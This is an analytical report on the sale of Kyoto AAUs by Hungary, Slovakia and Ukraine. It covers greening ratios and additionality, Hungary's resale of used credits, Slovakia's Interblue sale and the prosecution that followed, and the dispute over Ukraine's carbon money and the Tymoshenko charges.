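Under the project mechanisms, the cost of proving additionality and verifying each saving had kept out many small projects, and a renovation programme may cover thousands of flats. Sharmina and colleagues therefore favoured simpler checks, with standard assumptions for each type of building and random inspections. They also called it worrying that most sellers had no explicit rule on additionality.

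The crediting period is the span of years over which a scheme counts a project's savings. The AAUs covered emissions between 2008 and 2012, but insulation installed in 2011 saves fuel for decades, so the choice of end date can change the total savings counted severalfold.

### The greening ratio

The greening ratio is the number of tonnes cut with the proceeds, divided by the number of AAUs sold. If the seller spends all the proceeds on cuts, this is the same as the price of an AAU divided by the cost of cutting a tonne:

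greening ratio = tonnes cut ÷ AAUs sold = price per AAU ÷ cost per tonne cut

Suppose a government sells one million AAUs at €10 each and spends the €10 million on emission cuts that cost €50 per tonne. It cuts 200,000 tonnes, a ratio of 0.2 tonnes per AAU sold. If the buyer uses the AAUs to emit a million tonnes that it would otherwise have avoided, total emissions end up 800,000 tonnes higher. The increase is smaller if the buyer would have emitted some of those tonnes anyway. It is larger if some of the cuts would have happened without the spending. If half of them would have, the true ratio is 0.1.

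The €50 depends on the crediting period. Imagine that the government uses the €10 million to insulate buildings at the start of 2011, and that this saves 20,000 tonnes a year:

| Savings counted until the end of | Tonnes cut | Cost per tonne (€) | Greening ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 40,000 | 250 | 0.04 |
| 2020 | 200,000 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 2050 | 800,000 | 12.50 | 0.8 |

The buildings and the money are the same in every row. A long crediting period is reasonable for insulation that lasts forty years, but it assumes that nobody would have renovated the buildings in the meantime. That assumption becomes harder to believe as the decades pass, since old buildings need repairs and governments tighten building codes.

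A ratio of 1, meaning one tonne cut for each AAU sold, would fully offset the sale if all the cuts were additional. Sharmina and colleagues call this ideal but doubt that it was feasible. If an AAU sells for €10, the cuts can cost no more than €10 per tonne. If the scheme counts savings only until 2012 and nobody else contributes money, only investments that pay for themselves very quickly are cheap enough, and owners tend to make those anyway. A high ratio can therefore be a warning sign. The seller may have found cheap savings that everyone had overlooked, but it may also have paid for work that owners would have done without the money.

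Co-financing raises the ratio but doesn't remove this difficulty. If building owners pay half the cost and the scheme counts all the savings, the ratio in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.4. How much of that increase is real depends on whether the owners would have spent their half without the grant.

The ratio also leaves out what happens to the seller's own allowances. Every tonne Hungary cut before 2013 left one more unused AAU in its registry. If Hungary later sold that AAU as well, the buyer could emit the tonne that the insulation had saved.

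### The rules in Hungary, Latvia and Romania

Hungary's parliament approved its law in June 2007, and the detailed regulations followed by the end of the year. Latvia had its legal framework and institutions in place by October 2008, while Romania had only general legislation. The table gives the rules as they stood in late 2008, when Latvia and Romania had not yet settled all of them, according to Sharmina and colleagues:

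| | Hungary | Latvia | Romania |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the money goes | Special account at the environment ministry | State treasury, then a climate fund | Environmental Fund or a unit in the ministry |
| Greening | Hard only | Hard and soft | Hard and soft |
| Additionality | Measured cuts beyond what other support requires | No information | Not required |
| Verification | Calculations and spot checks; ISO standard for large projects | Undecided | None or simplified |
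| Savings counted until | 2020 for buildings, 2012 for the rest | Undecided | After 2012, with no fixed end |

Latvia planned yearly financial audits and checks that projects matched their plans, much as Hungary did. Romania meant to check mainly that the projects went ahead. Without a baseline, it could show buyers that it had carried out the projects, but not how many tonnes of emissions they had saved. A Romanian AAU might still have financed useful work, but a buyer could not calculate its greening ratio.

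None of the three countries guaranteed a minimum ratio. Even Hungary planned to calculate its ratio only afterwards, so its buyers relied on good procedures rather than a promised quantity of cuts.

### Hungary's sales and what they paid for

Hungary announced a sale of 2 million AAUs to Belgium in September 2008 and another of 6 million to Spain in November. By 2010 it had signed four contracts for nearly 12 million units, worth 38 billion forints, according to the English summary of the State Audit Office of Hungary's 2011 *Audit on the Impacts of Actions Taken Against Air Pollution*. That is roughly €12 per unit at the exchange rate of early 2010, more than the €10 analysts had expected. But Hungary sold only about a tenth of the nearly 120 million units it had hoped to sell by 2012.

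The auditors could not tell whether the prices were good, because the contract files were incomplete and did not show how the ministry had arrived at the prices. They concluded that the ministry had not properly justified the sales. Hungary had also attracted its buyers with well-designed rules before it was ready to apply them. The green investment scheme started two years late, which delayed the projects and the emission cuts expected from them.

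The State Audit Office examined the spending again in Állami Számvevőszék's *Szén-dioxid kvóta ellenőrzése* (2016), which covers January 2013 to September 2015. Much of the money from the Kyoto sales was still there when that period began:

| | Unspent at the start (billion forints) | Spent during the period (billion forints) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 26.0 | 12.1 |
| 2014 | 13.9 | 2.7 |
| January–September 2015 | 11.2 | 6.5 |

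The 26 billion forints left at the start of 2013 equal about two-thirds of the revenue from the four contracts. The buyers' AAUs covered emissions from 2008 to 2012, so most of the money could not have reduced emissions in those years. A delay of a few years matters less for the climate than whether the cuts eventually happen, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time. But the delay meant that buyers had met their Kyoto targets with allowances whose promised emission cuts were still mostly at the planning stage.

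By the end of the period covered by the 2016 audit, the government had, for example, committed 1.1 billion forints of the money to replacing windows and outside doors, and had begun paying out these grants. It had also committed 1.6 billion forints to buses that run on compressed natural gas, but had paid out none of this. The auditors found the spending lawful and in line with the national climate strategy, although the ministries had not used all the money they had offered to applicants.

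It is unknown how many tonnes of emissions the scheme saved. The ministries had set targets for efficiency and results for only parts of the process, and the auditors concluded that the conditions for a performance audit were not met. They observed that Hungary's emissions had fallen and that the revenue had served climate purposes. The fall is weak evidence that the grants worked, because emissions were already well below their 1980s level before the scheme spent anything. To cut one tonne for each AAU sold at €12, Hungary would have needed cuts costing only €12 per tonne. New windows probably cost more than that per tonne, unless the scheme counted several decades of savings.

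### Selling used credits

In 2010 Hungary found a way to sell part of its surplus without needing anyone to buy AAUs. The environment ministry (Környezetvédelmi és Vízügyi Minisztérium) described the affair to parliament in *Jelentés a visszavonultatott CER egységek értékesítésével kapcsolatban* (2010). The ministry had a strong interest in defending its conduct, but its report gives dates, prices and registry figures that outsiders did not have.

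By its account, the market for Hungarian AAUs had collapsed. In the autumn of 2009, buyers were asking for quotes on lots of 50 million. At the Copenhagen climate conference that December, countries failed to agree on a new treaty or on whether they could keep AAUs after 2012. By spring the ministry was negotiating over lots of 1 million. Camco, a carbon trading company, had taken an option in December to sell 10 million Hungarian AAUs in Japan at €9 each. In April it had buyers for only 5 million, at about €8. Opposition members of the parliamentary environment committee refused to support the sale.

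The ministry also blamed Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, whose report on the green investment scheme had reached the foreign press shortly before the Copenhagen conference. The ministry said that it had refuted the report's recommendations, but that the leak had kept it from taking advantage of the strong demand at the time. It's hard to know how many sales Hungary lost because of this, since prices fell for other reasons too. But the complaint suggests that the ministry thought buyers cared how well the scheme worked.

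In November 2008, Deutsche Bank's Budapest office had proposed another source of revenue. Companies in the EU carbon market could cover some of their emissions with certified emission reductions, the credits from Clean Development Mechanism projects. Hungarian companies had handed in 1.74 million of these for 2008. The government had to retire one Kyoto unit for each credit, but EU rules let it retire an AAU instead. Hungary had plenty of spare AAUs, so it could retire those and resell the credits.

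Suppose a project in a developing country cuts emissions by one tonne, and a Hungarian factory uses the resulting credit to emit one tonne. If Hungary retires the credit, the cut offsets the factory's emissions. If Hungary instead retires a spare AAU and sells the credit to a company in Japan, that company can emit another tonne, with no further cut to offset it. Hungary then has one spare AAU fewer and the world may have one more tonne of emissions, just as if Hungary had sold the AAU directly. But the buyer receives a project credit, a kind of unit that the promises about hot air did not cover.

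In December 2009 the EU's central registry began blocking companies from handing in the same credit twice, so the ministry decided to sell outside the EU. It first agreed on a price of €8.25 with a Japanese trading house, but better offers arrived before the two sides signed. The ministry then agreed to sell to a Hungarian company, Hungarian Energy Power, for about €9.10. The contract prohibited using or selling the credits in the EU market. A European Commission official confirmed that EU law allowed sales outside the Union, but said the Commission opposed them and asked Hungary to wait, if possible, until a ministers' meeting on 15 March 2010. Hungary delivered credits on 9, 10 and 12 March.

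On 16 March a member of BlueNext, a carbon exchange in Paris, found 7,000 of the used credits in its account. The exchange had no system for filtering them out, so it suspended trading in this type of credit for three trading days. The Hungarian buyer had sent the credits to a London company's account, and BlueNext found that its members had bought them from that company outside the exchange. By May nobody had explained how the credits got past the ban in the contract. Sartor (2011), in *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS*, concluded that this was not technically fraud, but that there had clearly been "dishonest dealings" somewhere along the chain.

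Accounts differ on the size of the sale. Climate Action Network's *Banking of AAU Surpluses Considered Harmful* (2010) describes a sale of nearly 2 million credits to a firm in Hong Kong. The ministry's figures imply that it delivered about 795,000, because it ended the contract on 8 April with 949,000 unsold. A report carried by the Environmental News Network at the time also gave about 800,000, and quoted a Japanese environment official who saw no problem with companies using such credits for their voluntary targets.

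Climate Action Network called the practice "laundering" and said it was appealing because project credits sold for slightly more than AAUs and came with fewer restrictions on the revenue. The price advantage was small. At €9.10 each, the 795,000 credits brought in about €7.2 million. The same number of AAUs would have raised €6.4 million at the April price of about €8, if Hungary had found a buyer. The point about restrictions fits this case less well, because the ministry planned to spend the money through the green investment scheme. It assigned half to making homes more energy-efficient, a quarter to lighting, a fifth to bus engines and the rest to administration.

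The lighting grants show that even an additional project could do little to cut emissions. Efficient bulbs save electricity, but Europe's power stations were already under the EU market's cap. When the stations emitted less, they could sell their unused allowances to other companies or save them for later, and emissions under those allowances could cancel out much of the cut.

Sartor argued that the incident had not harmed the environmental goal of the EU market, because the number of EU allowances stayed the same. This is true of the EU's own cap, since companies there could not use the credits for compliance again. But emissions could have risen outside the EU, where a buyer could use a credit that Hungary would otherwise have retired. *The recycled CER cabaret* (2010), by the Hungarian energy research centre REKK, makes the simpler objection that the credits had already been used for compliance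 and Hungary should have cancelled them.

In April 2010 EU governments approved rules that stopped the resale of used credits. According to the ministry, a government could either retire a used credit or keep it in a state account, and from 19 April the central registry blocked any other transfer. Hungary chose to keep its unsold credits, partly because it might be able to carry them over after 2012, and planned to retire AAUs in place of all 1.74 million credits. The rules thus still allowed a government to meet its Kyoto obligations with spare AAUs and keep the credits. By the end of 2010, according to UNFCCC figures, Hungary had retired 49.6 million AAUs and no project credits, although its companies had used such credits for both 2008 and 2009.

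## Slovakia: a secret sale to an unknown company

In November 2008, the month Hungary announced its sale to Spain, Slovakia sold 15 million AAUs to Interblue Group, a five-month-old American company. Slovakia received €5.05 per unit, less than half of Hungary's average price. Twelve days later Interblue resold the units for €8.20 each.

The most detailed account is *Uznesenie* (Krajská prokuratúra v Bratislave, 2025), the Bratislava regional prosecutor's decision to end a fraud case against three people because the time limit for prosecution had passed. It summarises letters, contracts and testimony from Slovakia and four other countries, with the names blacked out. No court has tested the prosecutor's conclusions, so the dates and prices are more reliable than the claims about what anyone intended.

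### How the ministry chose its buyer

NEDO, a Japanese government agency, tried to open talks about Slovak AAUs in 2006 and 2007, according to US Embassy Bratislava's *FICO CALLS FOR END TO CO2 PERMITS DEAL* (2009), a confidential diplomatic cable. NEDO wanted Slovakia to promise to spend the proceeds on environmental projects before discussing a sale. Japanese officials told the embassy that they had pursued the Slovaks aggressively but got little response.

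Japanese companies visited the environment ministry in February 2008 and said they wanted to buy. By the prosecutor's account, the ministry never asked them for a price. A draft directive from that month would have put the whole sale in the hands of two officials, the heads of the ministry's environmental quality section and its air protection department. The minister, Jaroslav Izák, objected and suggested a commission that included industry representatives. The ministry dropped the directive, but the same two officials handled the sale anyway. The contacts with Interblue went as follows:

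| Date in 2008 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 June | The ministry writes that it can sell 15 million AAUs a year and asks for an offer |
| 11 June | Date on the enquiry that the ministry's letter answers |
| 12 June | Interblue's founders set up the company in Washington State |
| 23 June | Interblue offers €4.95 per AAU for 15 million |
| 14 July | Interblue raises its offer to €5.05 |
| 16 September | The buyer's side offers €6.05 for 10 million |
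| 15 October | The cabinet considers the sale |
| 13 November | The new minister, Ján Chrbet, signs a contract for 15 million at €5.05 |
| 25 November | Interblue resells the units |

The ministry's reply is dated a day before the enquiry, which the prosecutor took as a sign that the two sides had arranged the exchange beforehand. A clerical error could also explain the reply's date, although the ministry's stamp on it shows the same date.

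Slovakia held no tender or auction. A ministry employee testified that when an American company came to present a proposal, one of the accused said that Slovakia had already settled the sale. A former Czech deputy environment minister testified that Slovak officials had told him they expected $4 to $7 per tonne, and that he had answered that the Czech Republic expected at least €10. If he remembered correctly, Slovak officials knew before the signing that their price was low.

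The ministry told the cabinet that Interblue traded in emission allowances. According to the prosecutor, the company had never traded any and had no capital to pay for them. *The €45m ‘crime’ with no perps* (Balogová, 2011) reported that its registered address was a lock-up garage.

### Why early reports gave other figures

When the opposition began asking about the sale in spring 2009, Chrbet replied that the contract was confidential and that he needed Interblue's permission to disclose it. Balogová (2009), in *Another SNS minister, another dodgy deal*, reported that Interblue had bought 10 million AAUs at €6.05. These are exactly the terms of the September offer, so the figures probably came from that letter or from someone who knew about it. The reported price also equals the final price of €5.05 plus a €1 bonus that Interblue promised to pay later.

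The ministry made the figures hard to check. When it put the contract on its website in May 2009, it deleted the number of units and the total payment, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Opposition MP Freso says Interblue contract resembles 'garage sale'*. The full terms came out later, but a late-2012 article in the same newspaper still gave the number of units as 10 million in one paragraph and 15 million in another.

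### Who earned what

A chart by OCCRP, an international network of investigative journalists, names the companies that the prosecutor's office blacked out. Interblue sold the units to Asuka Green Investment, which sold them to three Japanese electricity companies: Tokyo, Kansai and Tohoku. The prices in the chart match the prosecutor's:

| Sale | Price per AAU (€) | Value of 15 million AAUs (million €) |
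| --- | --- | --- |
| Slovakia to Interblue | 5.05 | 75.75 |
| Interblue to Asuka | 8.20 | 123.00 |
| Asuka to the electricity companies | 9.50 | 142.50 |

The last total assumes that the electricity companies bought all 15 million units, since OCCRP gives no quantities for them.

Interblue's margin was therefore €47.25 million before costs, and the prosecutor used this figure as the minimum loss to the state. The Slovak Spectator's *Interblue* (2010) gave a profit of €45 million because it put the resale price at €8. The police once estimated the damage at about €66 million, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Special Prosecutor’s Office publishes list of emission scandal profiteers* (2014). That implies a price of roughly €9.45, close to what the electricity companies paid. The prosecutor's figure is safer, because a buyer paid €8.20 within two weeks, whereas the police estimate assumes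 that Slovakia could have sold without a middleman.

Ten companies with six people behind them shared the money, according to Swiss data described in *Interblue mystery begins to unravel* (Balogová, 2014). Interblue's registered owner, a professional golfer who had worked as a private banker in Switzerland, testified that his share of the profit was €500,000.

Ján Slota, whose Slovak National Party was the junior coalition partner and controlled the ministry, defended the price. He argued that prices had dropped quickly in late 2008, and that Slovakia would have struggled to sell anything if Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had offered a third of their units. The fear of a glut was reasonable, but Interblue's quick resale showed that demand had not yet disappeared. Interblue's director wrongly told investigators that Slovakia had to sell fast because its units would expire at the end of 2008.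 A Swiss government climate official confirmed to them that AAUs had no expiry date.

### The bonus and the option

Slovakia and Interblue signed two additions to the contract, in December 2008 and February 2009. These required Slovakia to spend the proceeds on green projects, as in a green investment scheme, and Interblue to pay another €1 per AAU, or €15 million, if Slovakia did so. But Interblue got to decide which projects counted. It could therefore save €15 million by rejecting them, whereas an ordinary buyer in such a scheme had already paid in full and saved nothing by rejecting a project.

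Slovakia spent millions insulating blocks of flats, a common use of AAU money in the region. In December 2009 Interblue's representative said that the projects were not well defined and that the company would not pay, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Slovak Environment Minister says emissions contract with Interblue Group is terminated* (2010). A year later the ministry gave up trying to collect the bonus and filed a criminal complaint for fraud. Prosecutors rejected the complaint in 2011. They agreed that Slovakia had signed a very bad contract, but found that this did not prove intent to defraud the country.

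Interblue had already resold the units when it agreed to the green clause. One witness said that its managers had discussed with the eventual buyer how the money would be used and how to check this. The Japanese side may therefore have asked for the clause, as NEDO had earlier wanted a similar promise.

The contract also gave Interblue an option to buy more AAUs at €5.05 each. Reports from 2010 and 2011 give the quantity as 35 million, and later ones as 20 million. In March 2010 the ministry hoped to sell its remaining units at around €8 each. At that price, an option on 35 million was worth about €103 million to Interblue, more than twice its margin on the original sale.

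That month the environment minister, Jozef Medveď, declared the contract over. Interblue's owners had dissolved the American company in December 2009, and a Swiss company called Interblue Group Europe had not proved that it was the legal successor. Medveď planned to sell 67 million units, including the 35 million under option. By late 2012 the market price was about €1, and in 2013 Spain agreed to buy only 7 million of the 27 million units under discussion, according to *Police halt inquiry into hazy emissions deal* (Balogová 2013).

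The affair may have driven away some buyers. According to The Slovak Spectator's *State drops €15m Interblue claim* (2010), Medveď's successor, József Nagy, said it had harmed the country's image and that the Japanese ambassador had asked him about it. But Hungary's ministry saw demand for AAUs collapse by early 2010, so Slovakia would probably have struggled to sell 67 million units at €8 each anyway.

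### Dismissals, charges and the lawsuit

Prime Minister Robert Fico dismissed Chrbet in May 2009 over the sale. He dismissed the next minister, Viliam Turský, that August for failing to end the contract, and the Slovak National Party eventually lost control of the ministry. But the opposition politician Pavol Frešo said that Fico removed Chrbet as soon as Chrbet was ready to cancel the deal.

The criminal case lasted fifteen years. The police stopped investigating in October 2013 because they saw no crime, and the general prosecutor's office agreed in 2014, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia wins €34-million dispute in the emission sale scandal* (2020). But in October 2022 the police charged three people with fraud: the two officials who had handled the sale and an unofficial adviser to the ministry who had become a project manager for Interblue. One of the officials testified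 that the talks with other bidders had been a formality, meant to discourage them.

The case ended in May 2025 without a conviction or an acquittal. The prosecutor who ended it thought the evidence supported the charges, but the time limit for prosecution had passed. A criminal law reform in August 2024 had lowered the maximum sentence for the offence, which shortened the time limit from twenty years to ten. The shorter limit had expired in December 2018, almost four years before the police brought charges.

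The evidence about political parties is weaker. *People close to SNS benefited from emission scandal, files show* (The Slovak Spectator, 2015) cites a report by the newspaper Sme, based on police files, that some of the money reached companies close to the Slovak National Party and helped to finance an aeroplane that Slota flew. In 2014 the opposition politician Daniel Lipšic published a list of beneficiaries that included a businessman close to Smer, Fico's party. The businessman was not on the official list, and Lipšic conceded that his own list might be unreliable. The businessman denied any part in the sale, and Fico denied that his party was involved. None of these claims has led to a conviction.

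The civil case did reach a final judgment. Interblue Group Europe sued the ministry for €34.6 million in December 2016. The district court rejected the claim in December 2020, and the regional court upheld that decision in January 2022. In January 2025 the ministry announced that it had definitively won and that the Supreme Court had awarded it more than €2 million in costs, according to TASR's *Taraba* (2025). Slovakia avoided a further loss but did not recover any of Interblue's profit.

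### Why nobody stopped the sale

If a ministry sells an office building at half its value, an auditor can compare the price with a valuation or with what the state paid for it. Slovakia's AAUs had no valuation, and the state had paid nothing for them. No public service depended on them either, so €75.75 million could look like a windfall.

Governments sold AAUs through private contracts and often kept the terms secret, so there was no public market price either. Slovak ministers were even less able than Hungary's auditors to judge a price, because their information came from the people arranging the sale.

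Above all, a handful of people in one ministry could arrange the whole sale. By the prosecutor's account, they kept the ministry's emissions trading specialists out of the talks. The legal department gave the contract a number without reviewing it, because nobody had attached the text to the email. When one specialist called that department to warn about errors in the information prepared for the cabinet, the call was answered by the adviser, who had no formal post at the ministry and, in the prosecutor's view, was already working for Interblue.

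There was no effective check from outside either. The European Commission told American diplomats that it was watching the case but would take no formal action. By August 2009 the embassy thought Slovakia might still get out of the option but was unlikely to recover the 15 million units, since Interblue had apparently sold them on to Japan.

An auction would probably have prevented most of the loss. Interblue could not have won at €5.05 against a company willing to pay €8.20, and officials would have had much less freedom to choose the buyer. But an auction might not have raised €10 per unit. NEDO would not discuss a purchase without an agreement on green spending, so Slovakia would first have had to set up a credible scheme.

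Publishing the contract before the transfer would have been a better safeguard than a published market price, which might have alerted the cabinet but would not have stopped officials who already knew that the Czechs expected €10. Since January 2011, Slovak state contracts have taken effect only once they are online, as OSW's *Slovakia* (2011) explains. Under that rule, journalists and the opposition could have seen the price while the units were still in Slovakia's registry, though they would have had to act quickly. The rule does not cover negotiations, and in November 2012 the environment minister still refused to say what price he was discussing with Spain, calling it a business secret.

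None of these safeguards would have changed how much the electricity companies could emit. The companies paid €9.50 per AAU, and a better deal for Slovakia would only have moved the middleman's profit into the state budget. Slovakia could have spent the extra €47.25 million on emission cuts. At €50 per tonne, the illustrative cost used for the greening ratio above, that would have paid for 945,000 tonnes of cuts, about 6 per cent of the 15 million tonnes of allowances it sold.

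## Ukraine: the sale to Japan and the dispute over the money

NEDO, the Japanese agency that could not get Slovakia to discuss green spending, had more success with Ukraine. On 18 March 2009 it signed a contract with Ukraine's National Environmental Investment Agency to buy 30 million AAUs (NEDO, *ウクライナと割当量購入契約を締結*, 2009). The contract reserved the proceeds for environmental work. Less than two years later, Ukrainian prosecutors charged former prime minister Yulia Tymoshenko with using some of the money to pay pensions.

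### The sales

According to *Ukraine to return unspent AAU cash to Japan* (Garside, 2016), the Japanese government and several Japanese companies eventually bought 44 million AAUs. Spain bought another 3 million. The newspaper Kyiv Post put the revenue from all 47 million at 4.7 billion hryvnias. The parties did not disclose the price, but the National Ecological Centre of Ukraine, an environmental group that followed the spending for years, puts it at about €10 per unit, or €470 million in all, in its *Review of funds expenditure obtained under the international emissions trading in Ukraine*.

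Ukraine had hoped to sell far more. In May 2009 the government said it wanted to sell 100 million AAUs to a Swiss company and 50 million to a partnership in New Zealand, and in July Tymoshenko spoke of earning $2 billion, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine to sell carbon emission rights to Spain*. The 47 million AAUs it sold were less than 2 per cent of its surplus. Ukraine sold roughly 600 million units in total, but most were project credits from Joint Implementation.

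### What the contracts required

The terms of the Japanese sale followed the *Guideline for Implementing the Green Investment Scheme (GIS)* from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, which both governments signed. Ukraine's agency transferred the AAUs first, and NEDO paid once it had confirmed that they had arrived. The agency then pooled the money in an account for environmental projects and sent NEDO a list of proposals. The agency could fund only projects that NEDO had approved, and it had to send NEDO an annual report on the spending and the emission cuts. The contracts also had to include a procedure for repaying unused money.

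Ukraine also had to spend the money before 2012 and accept outside inspections and site visits by the buyer, according to *GIS Developments in Ukraine* (Kushko, 2009), a Ukrainian presentation given in Tokyo in October 2009.

The rules on what counted as a project were looser. A project could qualify by preventing pollution even if it did not cut greenhouse gas emissions, and the guideline required neither additionality nor a minimum greening ratio. Ukraine's budget law for 2010 was stricter, allowing only projects that directly cut emissions. Japan also had a commercial interest in the spending. NEDO announced that part of the money would promote Japanese environmental technology, and Tymoshenko promised to choose only Japanese companies, as The Japan Times' *After selling CO2 rights, Ukraine to buy green tech solely from Japan* (2009) reported.

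### What Ukraine bought

Most of the projects were repairs to public buildings. By June 2011 the government had approved 871 projects, according to the news site ForUm. Of these, 830 were for insulation, windows and doors in buildings such as schools and hospitals, 40 were for new boilers, and one was for cleaning up water from a coal mine. The National Ecological Centre counted only 363 approvals that December, out of 987 proposals, so the two sources probably counted different stages of approval. One of the Japanese deals paid for hundreds of Toyota Prius hybrids for the police. Kyiv's metro later received modernised carriages, and Ukraine was still completing projects in 2021, according to Mind's *Energy certification for green investment projects is now mandatory*. The original deadline was in 2012.

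The emission cuts were small for the money. The National Ecological Centre calculated the costs from the investment agency's own data:

| | Projects finished by the end of 2011 | All 987 proposed projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 37 | 987 |
| Cost (million €) | 3.5 | 340 |
| Emissions saved per year (tonnes) | 2,737 | 247,577 |
| Cost per tonne of yearly saving (€) | 1,278 | 1,373 |

A project that costs €1,373 for each tonne it saves per year would have to keep saving for 137 years to bring its cost down to €10 per tonne, the price of one AAU. If the savings last 30 years, the greening ratio is at most about 0.2. Such projects do little to offset the emissions that the AAUs allowed, although warmer schools and lower gas bills are worth having.

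Ukraine's state auditor, the Accounting Chamber, found in its *Audit of the state budget funds* that the spending in 2010 and 2011 complied with Ukrainian and international law, but that the environment ministry had not managed the money effectively. The National Ecological Centre visited projects around the country in 2013 and found that few were cost-efficient and many were late.

### The pension charge

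Tymoshenko narrowly lost the February 2010 presidential election to Viktor Yanukovych and left office in March. In October, auditors hired by the new government accused her of using the carbon money to fill a gap in the pension fund, according to The Moscow Times' *Tymoshenko Charged* (2010). On 20 December prosecutors charged her with abuse of power. The charge, which she read aloud to reporters, was that she had "unilaterally decided" to spend part of the carbon money on the state budget's pension payments, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Ex-Prime Minister Tymoshenko Charged With Abuse Of Office*.

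By August 2011 the accusation had narrowed. According to *Legal Monitoring in Ukraine II* (2011), a report by the Danish Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that observed the trials of former ministers, Tymoshenko was accused of ordering that €380 million earmarked for the environment be converted into hryvnias and deposited in a general Treasury account. The alleged loss was the central bank's commission on the exchange, about 2 million hryvnias (less than €200,000).

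Her two defences seem to contradict each other. She said the carbon money was intact, but she also said, "I paid pensions to people, but this is not a crime". In a statement carried by ForUm, she said that a Japanese audit had found the money where it should be, and that the new government had confirmed this in writing to the Japanese embassy. She also told reporters that the pensions came from a budget line with no set purpose.

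Both parts can be true if a government keeps its cash in one account. Suppose the Treasury holds 100 hryvnias, including 30 recorded for green projects, and pays out 90 in pensions. Only 10 hryvnias remain, but the books still show 30 for green projects. When next month's taxes arrive, the Treasury can cover the 30 again. A prosecutor can say that 20 hryvnias of green money went to pensioners, while the minister can say that the green fund never lost anything. Tymoshenko said she had spent nearly five hours explaining the single Treasury account to investigators, according to UNIAN's *Tymoshenko requests that criminal case against her be dropped*.

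Later events partly support her. Yanukovych's government signed large contracts to be paid from the carbon money, and in February 2014 the finance ministry authorised the release of 1.77 billion hryvnias as the remainder of the original 4.7 billion. So either the money was still there after she left office or the state had replaced it, though this does not show that the cash was there throughout 2009. Ukraine had until 2012 to spend it, so a government that borrowed the money for pensions and put it back could still have met the deadline. It is harder to say whether the borrowing broke the agreement. The guideline called for a fund reserved for environmental projects, and a general Treasury account does not fit that description well.

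### What the 2011 conviction was for

On 11 October 2011 a Kyiv court sentenced Tymoshenko to seven years in prison in a separate case. It found that she had exceeded her authority in 2009 by ordering the state gas company to sign an expensive import contract with Russia's Gazprom. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tymoshenko v. Ukraine* (2013) lists the Kyoto case separately, along with one about the purchase of ambulances. Prosecutors had combined those two cases in February 2011, according to JURIST's *Ukraine prosecutors bring more corruption charges against ex-PM Tymoshenko* (2011), but the Kyoto case was still under investigation when the Kyiv court convicted her.

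Some later reports blur the two. Garside, for example, wrote that she went to jail after accusations that included misappropriating at least €200 million from AAU sales. The order of events is correct, but a reader could think a court had found her guilty of misusing the carbon money.

There are also good reasons to distrust the prosecutions. The European Court of Human Rights found that Ukraine had detained Tymoshenko for purposes other than those the law allows. The Danish observer did not judge whether she was guilty, but thought that most of the charges against former ministers concerned ordinary political decisions, and saw signs of political motives in the Kyoto charge. Parliament freed her in February 2014. Her lawyer says in Kyiv Post's *Vlasenko* that the Supreme Court later found no crime in the gas case.

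### Sums that do not agree

Reports of the affair give many different amounts, partly because some refer to all the revenue and others to the part that prosecutors thought Tymoshenko's government had misused. DW's *Abuse of power* (2010) has the lowest:

| Sum | Source | What it refers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €470 million | National Ecological Centre of Ukraine | All 47 million AAUs |
| €440 million | Kyiv Post's *Ukraine returns 2.5 million euros in unspent ‘green investments’ to Japan* | Sales to Japan |
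| €380 million | Danish Helsinki Committee | Money converted into hryvnias |
| $378 million | Prime Minister Mykola Azarov, in The Moscow Times | Money from Japan that he said had disappeared |
| €320 million ($425 million) | Tymoshenko, in RFE/RL | Money that she said was intact |
| 2.3 billion hryvnias ($290 million) | Prosecutors, in The Moscow Times | Money misused |
| €151 million ($200 million) | DW | Minimum misused |

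The first two figures are consistent, since 44 million AAUs at €10 each make €440 million. The 4.7 billion hryvnias are also about right, at roughly ten hryvnias per euro. Azarov's $378 million is close to the $375 million at which Ukraine valued the first contract with NEDO, so he may have meant that contract alone. His figure is also numerically close to €380 million, so somebody may have confused dollars with euros.

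Reports differ on how much money was misused. A list of the cases against Tymoshenko that Kyiv Post published in late 2011 gives another figure, $350 million spent on pensions out of $480 million. Reports also differ on when the money arrived. One says Ukraine received the €320 million in December 2010, the month Tymoshenko was charged, but she had left office nine months earlier and could not have spent it. Others say the money arrived in 2009.

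### Shell companies and a small refund

The allegations about contracts awarded under Yanukovych were more serious. In April 2014, two months after his fall, Ukraine's tax ministry warned the finance ministry about 2.9 billion hryvnias in green contracts. The state had awarded them between 2012 and 2014 to eleven companies that the tax ministry called fictitious. According to Kyiv Post, one company had no registered employees but had won 286 million hryvnias of work on street lamps. Another had one employee, capital of 2,000 hryvnias and a contract for 361 million. The finance ministry blocked the payments. The investment agency denied that the companies were fraudulent and said that twenty official inspections that year had found no violations.

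Prosecutors also accused Yuriy Ivanyushchenko, a political ally of Yanukovych, of embezzling €16 million of the carbon money. An appeals court closed the case in February 2016 because the prosecutors had failed to pursue it. The new government also faced a scandal in December 2015, when a little-known company won a 480 million hryvnia tender for street lighting. The government suspended the deal, and the prime minister ordered an internal investigation.

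By then Japan had three times postponed the deadline for returning unspent money. Yanukovych's government had told Japan that all the money was gone, but an audit found about €20 million. After difficult talks, Japan let Ukraine keep €15 million for energy saving and metro trains and asked for €5 million back, about 1 per cent of what Japan had paid. By late February 2016 Ukraine had returned €2.5 million.

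The fund also lost value as the hryvnia fell from about 12 to the dollar in 2014 to 27 in early 2016, judging by the conversions in Kyiv Post's reports. The 1.77 billion hryvnias left in February 2014 would have shrunk from $148 million to $66 million even if no one had spent or stolen any of it. Kushko had told her Tokyo audience that Ukraine was keeping the money in foreign currency to avoid this risk. If the money was converted into hryvnias as prosecutors alleged, the fund probably lost more from the later devaluation than from the commission named in the charge.

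### Why earmarks are hard to enforce

A separate bank account would have settled the argument about pensions, because any withdrawal would have been visible. But a government can get around an earmark even when every payment from the account is proper. Suppose it plans to spend €100 million of tax revenue on school roofs, then receives €100 million for green projects. It can pay for the roofs with the green money and spend the tax revenue on pensions. The auditors will find new roofs and correct invoices, but the sale has in effect paid for pensions. To detect this, they would need to know what the government would have spent on roofs without the sale, which is the additionality problem again, applied to a whole budget.

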